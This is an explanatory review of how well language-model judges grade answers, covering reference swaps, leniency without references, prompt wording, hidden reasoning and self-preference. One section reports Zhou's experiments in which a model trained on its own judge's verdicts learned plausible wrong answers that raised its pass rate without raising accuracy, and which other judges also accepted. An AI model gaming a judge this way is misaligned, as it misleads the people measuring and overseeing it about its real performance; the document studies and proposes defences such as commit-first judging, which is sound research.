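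General-purpose models are poor at spotting invalid responses. When Liu and colleagues counted invalid responses as incorrect, GPT-4o gave the right label 76.4% of the time on average across four subject areas. When it had to give invalid responses a separate third label, this fell to 67.7%. Their own largest model, which had learned the third label in training, fell only from 90.8% to 89.4%. The general-purpose models tended to miss repeated text and truncation, which a program can detect more reliably. Liu and colleagues used a script to find repeated strings, and the software that runs a model normally records whether a reply hit its length limit.

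Gupta and Joshi report that some judges can also be led to accept empty or irrelevant replies, so it is safer to screen these out before judging.

### How well judges agree with people

The best result comes from an easy task. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) gave six models a list of how often each combination of letters had occurred and asked for the most frequent one. A program marked the answers that followed the requested format, and the open model Llama 3.3 70B judged the rest. Its prompt contained little more than an instruction to mark a response correct if it conveyed the intended meaning of the expected answer. The judge's verdict matched a person's on 99 of 100 randomly chosen responses.

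With a sample of 100, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 5%, and the figure doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections. But there is little reason to doubt the judge's accuracy here. The answers were only a few letters long. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was also one of the models tested, and it answered at least 95% of these questions correctly, so it would rarely have disagreed with the reference.

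A judge can be much too strict on longer answers. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about South Korean fire-safety law, using official replies from the National Fire Agency as references. GPT-4o judged the answers, including its own. The researchers then graded GPT-4o's answers themselves and found the following shares.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
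|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o accepts** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **GPT-4o rejects** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The FPR is 0.9 / 28.0, or about 3%, and the FNR is 10.8 / 72.0, or 15%. The people accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge accepted 62.1%, so the model's score was almost ten points too low. GPT-4o was grading its own answers, so any self-preference it had was too weak to make it lenient here.

The strictness probably comes from the prompt and from what the judge could see. The judge had to give a 1 or a 0, with no explanation, for whether the answer was correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer". Chae and colleagues found that when the official reply was short, the judge tended to penalise more detailed answers. The human markers could check the extra details against the relevant legal texts, but the judge had only the official reply. Chae and colleagues also suggest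 that the judge rejected some correct answers for being too vague. Both may have happened, because "sufficiently comprehensive" doesn't specify how much detail to require. The few false acceptances included generic answers that left out a necessary detail, such as the ministry concerned.

Cai and colleagues' judge on MATH-500 had a higher FPR (33.6%) than FNR (16.2%), the reverse of the legal judge. Its J is 0.50, compared with 0.82 for the legal judge, but a judge with a lower J can still produce a more accurate score.

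| True accuracy | Pass rate with the legal judge's error rates | Pass rate with the MATH-500 judge's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 62.1% | 69.7% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 43.6% |

The MATH-500 judge's two kinds of error almost cancel out when the true accuracy is 72%, but when it is 20%, the judge's score is more than twice the true accuracy.

These studies used different judges and different tasks, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference comes from each. Liu and colleagues' test set, VerifierBench, gives a fairer comparison because every judge marks the same responses. They started with more than 1.3 million responses from 53 models and removed those on which three small judges agreed. They then removed those on which a stronger judge gave the same verdict across several prompts, and had people label the rest. After further filtering, 2,817 responses remained, of which 39%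 were correct. The table gives each judge's F1 score.

| Type of answer | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | CompassVerifier 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 81.9 | 91.0 | 87.6 | 97.0 |
| Short text | 54.4 | 64.7 | 66.3 | 79.8 |
| Several sub-questions | 37.0 | 44.7 | 52.0 | 89.2 |
| Sequence | 35.4 | 43.3 | 54.1 | 74.6 |
| Number | 29.5 | 31.6 | 48.9 | 74.7 |
| Formula | 11.0 | 22.9 | 39.3 | 71.4 |

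These scores are far below what the same judges would get on ordinary responses, because the test keeps only disputed cases. Multiple choice also benefits from a larger share of correct answers, but the gap between letters and formulas is much too large for that to explain fully.

GPT-4o judged formulas with 67.2% accuracy, but combining this with its F1 score implies that it accepted only about 7 of the correct ones. CompassVerifier's largest model accepted about 86, so GPT-4o must have rejected more than 90% of the correct formulas. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues asked for a verdict without any working, and deciding whether two long formulas are equal often takes some algebra. A prompt that forbids the judge to solve the problem should therefore still let it work out whether the two answers are equivalent.

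This result also casts doubt on the common view that judges are biased towards accepting answers. Liu and colleagues suggest this bias because most of the disputed responses turned out to be wrong, and Gupta and Joshi repeat the argument. But if most responses to these questions were wrong, most of the disputed ones would be too, even with unbiased judges. The legal judge and GPT-4o on formulas both erred mainly by rejecting correct answers. The direction of the bias has to be measured for each combination of judge, prompt and task.

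### When the judge doesn't believe the reference

The swapped-reference experiment by Lee and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, shows that a judge can fail on very simple comparisons if the reference conflicts with the judge's own knowledge. They tested 13 judges on four sets of factual questions. For each question, they prepared two one-sentence candidate answers, one giving the original reference answer and the other giving a false answer. Each judge graded both candidates against the original reference, then again with the false answer as the reference. The judges were told to compare each candidate with the reference, so swapping the reference also swapped the correct verdicts.

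An ordinary evaluation can use a false key by accident, because keys go out of date, and some datasets deliberately contain invented facts. The design also makes the comparison trivial, so if a judge fails, a difficult formula or an ambiguous phrase is very unlikely to be the reason.

Lee and colleagues chose the false answers in two main ways. In a random swap, they took another answer of the same type from the same dataset, so that Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* became Bing Russell, an American actor. In a plausible swap, they used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as saying that Iceland is made up of "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes". They kept only false answers that the judges did not accept as true.

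Random swaps did much more damage. The table shows results for nine of the judges on SciQ, a set of science questions, after a random swap. A judge that rejected every answer would have an accuracy of 50%.

| Judge | Change in accuracy (points) | Accepts answers that match the false reference | Accepts the original answer, which contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −59.8 | 30.3% | 57.9% |
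| Qwen-2.5-72B | −57.6 | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B | −49.3 | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | −48.7 | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-3-4B | −44.3 | 18.3% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | −41.1 | 32.1% | 18.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | −40.0 | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | −13.8 | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | −2.3 | 98.8% | 8.2% |

The last two columns are the TPR and the FPR when the false reference counts as the standard. They are nearly equal for GPT-4o, so its J is about zero. J is negative for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B.

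After random swaps, GPT-4o lost more points on SciQ than on the other three datasets, where it lost between 27 and 37. After plausible swaps, it lost 22.0 points on SciQ and between 8 and 13 on the others. These smaller losses are probably the better guide to practice, since a real mistake in an answer key is more likely to be a plausible wrong answer than a random one.

Several findings suggest that the cause is the strength of the judge's belief. The judges were less accurate when the false reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, perhaps because they had learned enough about the famous person to be confident the reference was wrong. They also did worse on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly. When Lee and colleagues used each judge's own answer as the swapped reference, on questions where that answer differed from the original, the loss in accuracy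 was close to zero. The judges evidently understood the task and could grade against an unusual reference when it matched their own belief.

Changing the prompt helped GPT-4o only partly. Telling it to rely solely on the reference reduced the loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, although the same instruction reduced the loss after plausible swaps. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one after a random swap. In every one, the judge had used its own knowledge to overrule the reference. In the Mowgli case, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan. So it is sensible that the Humanity's Last Exam prompt forbids arguing with the reference, but this may not be enough for every judge.

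Lee and colleagues also claim that more capable judges are no safer, which is a fair description of the models that don't reason at length before answering. On questions taken from web searches, for example, Qwen-2.5-32B lost 30.4 points and the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B lost 23.7. But they also call the problem "a more fundamental limitation of current LLM judges", which their own results don't support. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points across eight tests. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8 points on SciQ, while the ordinary version of the same size lost 49.3. Size did help among the reasoning versions, since the 4B model lost 40.0.

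Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, but training a model to reason seems to help a lot. GPT-5 may differ from GPT-4o in many other ways, so we can't tell from its result which change mattered, but the result does show that a judge can follow a reference that contradicts the answer it would have given. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and there is no obvious reason why newer models of its kind should do worse, but checking any particular judge takes only a few dozen swapped references.

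### What this means for a self-judge

A self-judge is likely to face this conflict often. For example, a model that always averages the cyclist's two speeds has to mark its own answer of 25 km/h wrong because the key lists 24. The same faulty reasoning that produced the answer may also lead the model to mark it correct despite the key.

The closest match in Lee and colleagues' data is a candidate that gives the answer the judge believes when the reference gives a different one. When the reference on SciQ was swapped for a plausible alternative, judges accepted these candidates two to six times as often as they accepted wrong candidates with the original reference.

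| Judge | Accepts a wrong answer it doesn't believe | Accepts an answer it probably believes, against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 30.6% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 3.6% |

Reasoning models can make this error too. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B almost always accepted an answer that matched the false reference, but after random swaps it also accepted 76% of the original answers that contradicted that reference. Nearly all of its mistakes were therefore wrong acceptances, which would inflate the measured success rate of a model judging its own answers.

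In these experiments, however, the judge's belief was usually true and the reference false, whereas a model judging its own mistake has a false belief and a true reference. The test with the judge's own answers is closer to this case. The judge disagreed with the original reference on those questions, yet it marked candidates about as accurately against that reference as against its own answer. If the judge always followed its own belief, its verdicts using the original reference should have been far worse. Models may hold their wrong answers less firmly than their right ones, or recognise the right answer once they see it.

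This suggests that a self-judge with a trusted key is safer than the large losses on SciQ imply. The exceptions are probably widespread misconceptions, which a model may hold as firmly as facts. The candidates in the experiment were single sentences written by GPT-4o, so the test doesn't show what happens when a judge reads a full argument that it wrote itself. It seems wise to use a different model as the judge where possible, or at least to have one recheck a sample of the answers that the self-judge accepted, although two models can share a misconception.

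A judge can also help find wrong references by flagging those it disagrees with, as in the audits described earlier. An evaluator could prompt the judge to grade strictly by the reference, then note separately if the reference looks mistaken. A person can then correct the reference, and until then every model's answers are marked against the same standard.

### When a reference does harm

A reference works best when a question has one acceptable answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied the information they gave a judge that checked generated text for errors. A reference helped the judge on questions with a single answer but made it worse on news summaries.

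Showing the judge the original news article increased its precision, the share of its complaints that pointed to a real error. Adding a correct reference summary next to the article removed 82% of that gain. With only the reference summary, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.552, compared with 0.565 when it had neither the article nor the reference. Balanced accuracy is (1 + J) / 2, so J was only 0.10 and 0.13, respectively. The difference is too small to show that the reference was harmful by itself, but it clearly didn't help.

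This is probably because two good summaries of an article can include different facts. A judge that compares them may treat an extra fact as invented and a missing one as an omission, even if neither is a mistake. The legal judge seems to have the same problem when it penalises details that are absent from a short official reply.

For tasks like these, it is better to show the judge the source that the answer has to agree with. On a benchmark for checking claims against documents, Kumar and colleagues found that adding the source raised three judges' balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. The judge doesn't need the full text, since the most relevant 11% of it preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors. If only a reference answer is available, its author could list the facts that every correct answer must contain, and the prompt could allow other details that don't contradict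 them. The judge still wouldn't check details that the reference doesn't mention.

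## Asking for a verdict with no reference answer

Without a reference answer, a judge has only the question, the candidate answer and what it can work out, and it is much less accurate. On one set of 500 pairs, Kumar and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.919 (J = 0.84) for a judge given the reference answer, and 0.645 (J = 0.29) for a judge given neither the reference nor background information. They point out that part of the difference is mechanical, because a correct candidate repeats the reference.

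Most of the lost accuracy seems to come from accepting wrong answers. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, reports that judges accepted more than 96% of correct outputs but rejected less than 25% of wrong ones, so J was below 0.25. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found the same leniency in three languages. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts in the most extreme case. In a sample, the changed verdicts mostly agreed with human judgments. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on questions that have references before using it on questions that don't.

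### Three ways to ask

The simplest method is to show the judge the question and the candidate answer and ask for a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". Asking for a score instead doesn't solve the leniency problem. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on replies to 5,000 prompts and found that the ratings changed from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale. The judges rated overall quality, not just correctness, but similar bunching would make it hard to choose a cut-off for correctness.

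A researcher with access to the model's internal probabilities can get a finer measure than a written verdict. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true or false. They recorded the probability that the model gave to "true", which they called P(True). A cut-off, such as 0.5, turns this probability into a label. For their largest model, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general.

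Without worked examples in the prompt, though, the probabilities were poorly calibrated and stayed close to 50% for typical answers. Twenty examples improved the calibration considerably, but examples need known labels, which a researcher without ground truth may not have. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers. If four of the five answers to the cycling problem are 24 and one is 25, that is some evidence against 25.

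Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, tested the method on ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They computed

P(True) = σ(ℓ_true − ℓ_false),

where the two ℓ values are the model's raw scores for "True" and "False" as its next word, and σ is the logistic function, which converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. They measured how well this number separates correct from wrong answers with AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the share of answers that are correct.

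| Benchmark | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Approximate J at the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSQA (questions tied to one culture) | 51% | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| MMMLU (multilingual MMLU) | 52% | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| TriviaQA | 32% | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

The last column is a rough conversion from AUROC that assumes the scores of correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. Finding the best cut-off also requires labelled examples, and there is no reason to expect it to be 0.5 when calibration errors are this large. The labels for LSQA and TriviaQA are approximate because they come from an automated judge, which agreed with human reviewers on 82% and 90% of a sample, respectively.

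The scores can also depend on details unrelated to the answer. Yeom and colleagues changed only the language of the instruction asking whether each answer was correct. One correct French answer received a P(True) of 1.00 with English or French instructions and less than 0.001 with Chinese or Hindi ones. On average the effect was small, changing AUROC by at most 0.02 and calibration error by at most 0.04.

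P(True) is therefore more useful for deciding which answers to check by hand than for labelling them. It is an especially bad label for research on confidence because it is itself a confidence score. Using it as both the label and the confidence score would produce the correlated errors that Santilli and colleagues warned about.

In commit-first judging, the judge writes down its own answer before using the candidate's, and that answer in effect serves as the reference. If the judge has written "24 km/h", it then only has to detect that the candidate's answer of 25 is different.

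### How much the wording matters

Small models often fail to express a judgment when the instructions are awkward. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models with 7 to 14 billion parameters judged their own answers under different instructions. Their verdicts had an AUROC of 0.665 when the question was "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" and 0.617 when "No" meant correct. Across four such instructions, AUROC fell by an average of 0.13.

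The models still had the information internally. Jang and colleagues trained a simple predictor on the models' internal states under the ordinary question, then removed the part of the predictor that varied with the instructions. The predictor still reached an AUROC of 0.802 under the negated question. The practical advice is to ask whether the answer is correct, with "yes" meaning that it is.

A prompt's strictness can matter even more. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou had several judges review programs written by the small model Qwen3-1.7B, and used hidden tests to establish which programs worked. With a strict prompt, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 10% of the working programs and none of the faulty ones. With a more balanced prompt, it accepted 97% of the working programs and 92% of the faulty ones. About 30% of the programs worked, so the overall pass rate would be 3% with the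 strict prompt and 94% with the balanced one. J was at most 0.10 with either prompt, so the wording changed how often the judge accepted programs but not how well it could tell good ones from bad.

Zhou also let each judge choose among 16 programs for the same problem, then compared the share of chosen programs that the judge passed with the share that worked. A positive gap in the table means the judge passed more programs than worked.

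| Judge | Gap with the strict prompt | Gap with the lenient prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −10.6 points | +72.2 points |
| Ministral-3-8B | −9.4 points | +15.5 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | +52.2 points | +63.7 points |

A stricter prompt doesn't work for every model, because Gemma accepted far too many answers with either prompt. Without some labelled answers, a researcher can't tell which prompt gives the more accurate pass rate.

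### Why a wrong answer can look right

A judge that reads a candidate's solution can check whether each step follows from the last, but a consistent solution can still be wrong. For example, "The cyclist rides at 30 km/h and then at 20 km/h, so the average is 25 km/h" contains no contradiction and no arithmetic mistake. To find the error, the judge has to work out the time for each leg, which means solving the problem.

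*Variation in Verification* provides good evidence that wrong solutions can mislead judges by being internally consistent. Qwen2.5-72B, the reference-free verifier mentioned in the first section, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's errors were not simply on harder problems. The weaker models often contradicted themselves, whereas the stronger ones tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason correctly from it. A count of surface errors like self-contradiction across all the models showed the same trend.

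Faulty answer keys may account for some of the fall. Zhu and Kang's results suggest that answers marked wrong are more often correct when they come from a strong model, and a judge is right to accept those correct answers. Wrong keys are unlikely to explain most of a drop this large, but the true rejection rate for Qwen3-32B's errors is probably somewhat higher than 17%.

Judges wrongly reject answers for a different reason, which is that they often solve the problem themselves for comparison, even when nobody asks them to, and get hard problems wrong. In the hard set, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of false rejections. More capable judges don't help much on hard mathematics problems, where balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 (a J of 0.30) as the judges improved. *No Free Labels* (2025) compares a judge that can't solve the problem to a student grading an exam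 question they can't answer, without an answer key.

### Showing or hiding the reasoning

If a fluent solution can mislead a judge, hiding the solution and showing only the final answer might help. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* with ten judges, which had to give a verdict without writing any reasoning. The table shows results for 500 factual questions from web searches. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and 23.2% of them were correct. The paper reports errors as shares of all answers, and the table converts them into the rates used here.

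| Judge | TPR, answer only | FPR, answer only | J | TPR, with reasoning | FPR, with reasoning | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 50% | 0.35 | 96% | 86% | 0.10 |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 75% | 19% | 0.56 | 85% | 57% | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 30% | 0.58 | 83% | 29% | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% | 45% | 0.46 | 75% | 23% | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 29% | 0.62 | 56% | 8% | 0.48 |

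The reasoning made the two weaker judges accept many more wrong answers. Tu and colleagues conclude that stronger judges can use the reasoning as evidence, citing DeepSeek-V3.1, whose agreement with the true labels rose from 63.4% to 76.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement also rose, from 75.8% to 84.0%, but its J fell. It had started rejecting more answers, both right and wrong, which raises agreement when most answers are wrong. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the only judge that became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the improvement was small.

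The opposite illusion appears on GSM8K, where 94% of the answers were correct. Seeing the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's agreement from 75.2% to 94.6% but lowered its J from about 0.36 to 0.13. With the reasoning, it passed 99% of the answers, and a judge that passed all of them would have reached 94.0% agreement.

Even strong judges became more lenient when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1 instead of Qwen3-8B, which fits the finding that better models make more convincing mistakes. When a Qwen3 model judged answers immediately after writing them, it passed them at about the same rate as when it judged in a separate conversation with the reasoning visible. Seeing the reasoning seems to affect the judge's verdict more than knowing that the answer is its own.

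To test the role of fluency, Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth's orbit, to the start of the reasoning. The answers didn't change, but GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. Since 44.8% of these answers were correct, GPT-4o must have rejected at least 59% of the correct ones. Adding the same sentences at the end lowered its pass rate only to 39.2%. False sentences usually lowered pass rates further, but GPT-4o accepted slightly more answers when all four opening sentences were false than when all four were true.

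So it seems best to hide the reasoning from a weak judge and to test a strong judge with and without it. Hiding the reasoning only partly solves the problem, because every judge in the table still accepted at least 19% of the wrong answers.

### Training a model against its own verdicts

The studies so far measured judges on answers that were not written to be accepted by a judge. A model trained with rewards for answers that a judge accepts can learn to produce the kinds of wrong answer that the judge misses. Zhou tested this with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K.

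In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou then paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and trained the model to prefer the accepted ones. To measure true accuracy, Zhou compared answers to the 1,319 test questions with an answer key that neither the model nor the judge saw.

The judge's pass rate, averaged over three runs, rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. The judge's false positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.91. In a control experiment, Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key. This raised accuracy by three points without inflating the judge's pass rate, so the inflation came from the reward and not the training method.

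The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than before. They were well structured but contained arithmetic errors, and they had not acquired odd phrases that might trick the judge. Judges not used in the training also accepted them. The table shows one of the three runs.

| Judge | FPR before | FPR after | J before | J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
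| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Requiring all three judges to accept an answer barely helped. In its best run, the panel still passed 55% of the wrong answers, while Llama alone passed 57%. The panel's average over three runs was 65%. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, the panel would have passed about 47% of the wrong answers in its best run (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). Zhou's explanation is that all three judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so an answer that passes one tends to pass the others.

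Using the panel as the reward raised its false positive rate from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, also had a higher false positive rate, up from 56% to 85%. True accuracy didn't change.

The inflation does not always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs but did not rise in the other two.

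### How far the pass rate can exceed the accuracy

Subtracting the true accuracy *a* from the formula for the pass rate gives

pass rate − *a* = (1 − *a*) · FPR − *a* · FNR.

The FPR can't exceed 1 and the FNR can't be below 0, so

pass rate − *a* ≤ 1 − *a*.

Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but no experiment could violate it, because it only means that a pass rate can't exceed 100%. In the experiments, the gap reached 0.735 out of a possible 0.79 for the 4B model and 0.62 out of a possible 0.68 for the 8B model.

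The gap was much smaller when the model was more accurate. When Zhou let the 4B model reason before answering, its accuracy on a variant of GSM8K was 84% and the gap after training was 0.09. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but there were few of them to accept. Its labels would still be very poor for studying those remaining failures.

### Making the judge commit first

Zhou first told the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject the candidate if uncertain. After the self-training, this judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128. Under the commit-first rule, it accepted 1.2%, which is roughly one mistake, since the sample contained only about 90 wrong answers. In a larger test, the judge solved all 1,319 test questions without seeing the candidates, and Zhou accepted only the candidates that matched its answers. The FPR was again about 1%,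 and the TPR was 97%.

There is a simple limit on how many wrong answers such a judge can accept. Let *c* be the candidate answer and *s* the judge's own answer. The judge accepts only if *s* = *c*, so if *c* is wrong, *s* must be wrong too. Therefore

FPR = P(*s* = *c*, given that *c* is wrong) ≤ P(*s* is wrong, given that *c* is wrong).

The right-hand side is 1 minus the judge's accuracy on the questions that the candidate got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the questions when working alone, which puts the limit at about 0.07. Even if all its failures fell on the 80% of questions where the candidate was wrong, the limit would be 0.07 / 0.80, about 0.09. The measured FPR is lower still because two wrong answers usually differ.

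The limit also shows that the judge given the recompute prompt didn't follow it. If it had solved each problem independently and compared the answers, its FPR could not have been far above 0.07, but it was 0.719. Zhou concludes that seeing the candidate influenced the judge's supposedly independent solution.

That may be only part of the explanation. Zhou's standard prompt already told the judge to solve the problem independently, but it asked for the score in the first field and limited the whole reply to 256 tokens (word fragments). The judge therefore had to give its score before it could write out any reasoning. If the recompute prompt kept this format, commit-first judging may have done better partly because it put the answer before the verdict. In that case, commit-first judging would work just as well, but ordinary judges that reason before their verdict might be less vulnerable than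 Zhou's results suggest.

Committing first also helped Llama-3.1-8B, whose J rose from 0.08 to 0.91. Zhou then repeated the self-training, this time rewarding a candidate only if it matched an answer the judge had worked out without seeing the candidate. Across three runs, none of about 380 wrong answers passed. The new reward prevented the inflation, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

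### When committing first doesn't help

In these experiments, the judge had a large advantage over the writer, even though they were the same model. Zhou deliberately kept the writer's accuracy low, at about 20%, by turning off its reasoning mode and asking only for a final answer followed by an explanation. As a judge, the model could work the problems out and solved 93% of them. The setup is much like using a stronger model to write the reference.

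A self-judge usually has no such advantage, because the candidate is already the model's best attempt. With the invented rates from the earlier section on references, the model fails again on 70% of the questions it got wrong. The limit on its FPR is therefore 0.70, which is twice its FPR of 0.35 and offers little protection. If the model always averages the cyclist's two speeds, it will commit to 25 km/h and accept the candidate every time.

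Zhou's programming experiment comes closer to this situation. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems with its reasoning mode on, then judged them. When it chose among the 16, the rate at which it passed programs was 58.8 points higher than the share of chosen programs that worked. The gap grew to 63.7 points when the model had to commit to its own solution first, and to 66.4 when that solution had to be a complete program. The original gap has a margin of error of about eight points, so the increase could be noise, but committing didn't narrow the gap. Zhou's explanation is that the model's own solutions were mostly wrong.

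Larger judges did benefit from committing first. It reduced the gap for Qwen3-8B from 37.8 to 22.7 points, and Qwen3-14B did about as well. A gap of more than 20 points is still large, although choosing the most acceptable of 16 programs is a harsh test. When the 8B judge assessed only one program per problem, its gap fell to zero.

Before relying on commit-first judging, a researcher should therefore measure how often the judge can solve similar questions, which again requires a small set with trusted answers. The judge's accuracy on the questions the candidate got wrong is the most useful measure, because it limits the FPR. The judge's overall accuracy can be high even if it fails on nearly all of those questions.

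The method also needs a short answer that a program can match. Two correct programs or two good summaries can look completely different. If a judge wrote its own summary first, it would compare the candidate with just one of many acceptable outputs, and Kumar and colleagues found that references do harm in that situation. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a marking scheme or a set of executable tests instead, but leaves this for future work.

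## Testing whether a model favours its own wrong answers

A model that judges its own answers may pass most of them because they are good, because it is lenient with every model, or because it is more lenient with itself than with other models. Only the last is self-preference. General leniency raises every model's score, but self-preference can also cause the wrong model to rank first.

Suppose models A and B each answer 60% of the questions correctly, and A judges both. It accepts 95% of the correct answers from either model. It also accepts 30% of its own wrong answers, but only 20% of B's. The pass rates are

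A: 0.60 · 0.95 + 0.40 · 0.30 = 69%

B: 0.60 · 0.95 + 0.40 · 0.20 = 65%.

A seems to lead by four points, although the two models are equally accurate. In general, if both models have accuracy *a* and the judge has the same TPR for both, the false lead is

(1 − *a*) · (FPR on its own answers − FPR on the other model's answers).

The same false positive rates would produce a false lead of eight percentage points if both models were 20% accurate, but only half a point if both were 95% accurate.

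### Comparing false-positive rates

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measures self-preference by dividing the judge's FPR on its own failures by its average FPR on the failures of models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and the judge in the example above has a ratio of 1.5. The ratio counts only failures, so good answers can't raise it. General leniency mostly cancels out because it raises both rates.

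The experiment used twelve judges and criteria that a program can check, so the true verdicts were known. One benchmark, IFEval, contains instructions such as writing a reply without commas. The other, LiveCodeBench, contains programming problems, and the judge had to decide whether a program would pass each of 5,685 hidden tests. Every verdict was a yes or no on a single criterion.

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but most only slightly, and Pombal and colleagues count two as statistically significant. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, at 1.47, but it had failed only 32 criteria and wrongly accepted seven of them. The 95% interval for its ratio runs from 0.48 to 2.53, so the true ratio could easily be below 1.

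Some of the other ratios could not have been much higher. The smallest Gemma model accepted 96% of other models' wrong answers and 99% of its own. Since an FPR cannot exceed 100%, its ratio could not have been above 1.04. A ratio close to 1 is reassuring only if the judge also rejects a fair share of other models' wrong answers.

The ratios on LiveCodeBench were much larger for some judges. The last column of the table gives an estimate, from the formula above, of how many points self-preference added to the share of tests that the judge's own programs seemed to pass.

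| Judge | FPR, own failures | FPR, unrelated models' failures | Ratio | Points added to its own pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 2.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | −0.2 |

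GPT-5 could have a ratio of 20 and still be 97% accurate as a judge because very few of the programs it judged were its own failures. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 almost never accepted another model's failure. It wrongly accepted 128 of its own 337 failures, an FPR of 38%, but those errors were only about 0.2% of its roughly 68,000 verdicts on all twelve models' programs. Even if it had accepted all 337, its accuracy would have fallen by only about 0.3 points.

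Llama 4 Maverick's ratio was only 1.3, yet it gained over three times as many points as GPT-5 because it failed far more tests and its two FPRs still differed by 20 points. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how much a benchmark score will change. Reporting the two FPRs and the model's accuracy is better for that purpose.

A high ratio may also mean that the errors in the judge's own programs are unusually hard to spot. GPT-5 wrote the best programs in the study, and strong models tend to make more convincing errors (see the previous section). To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately the twelve judges had marked them. In the three harder groups in their main comparison, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15. In the easiest group that contained any of GPT-5's failed programs, GPT-5 accepted none of them.

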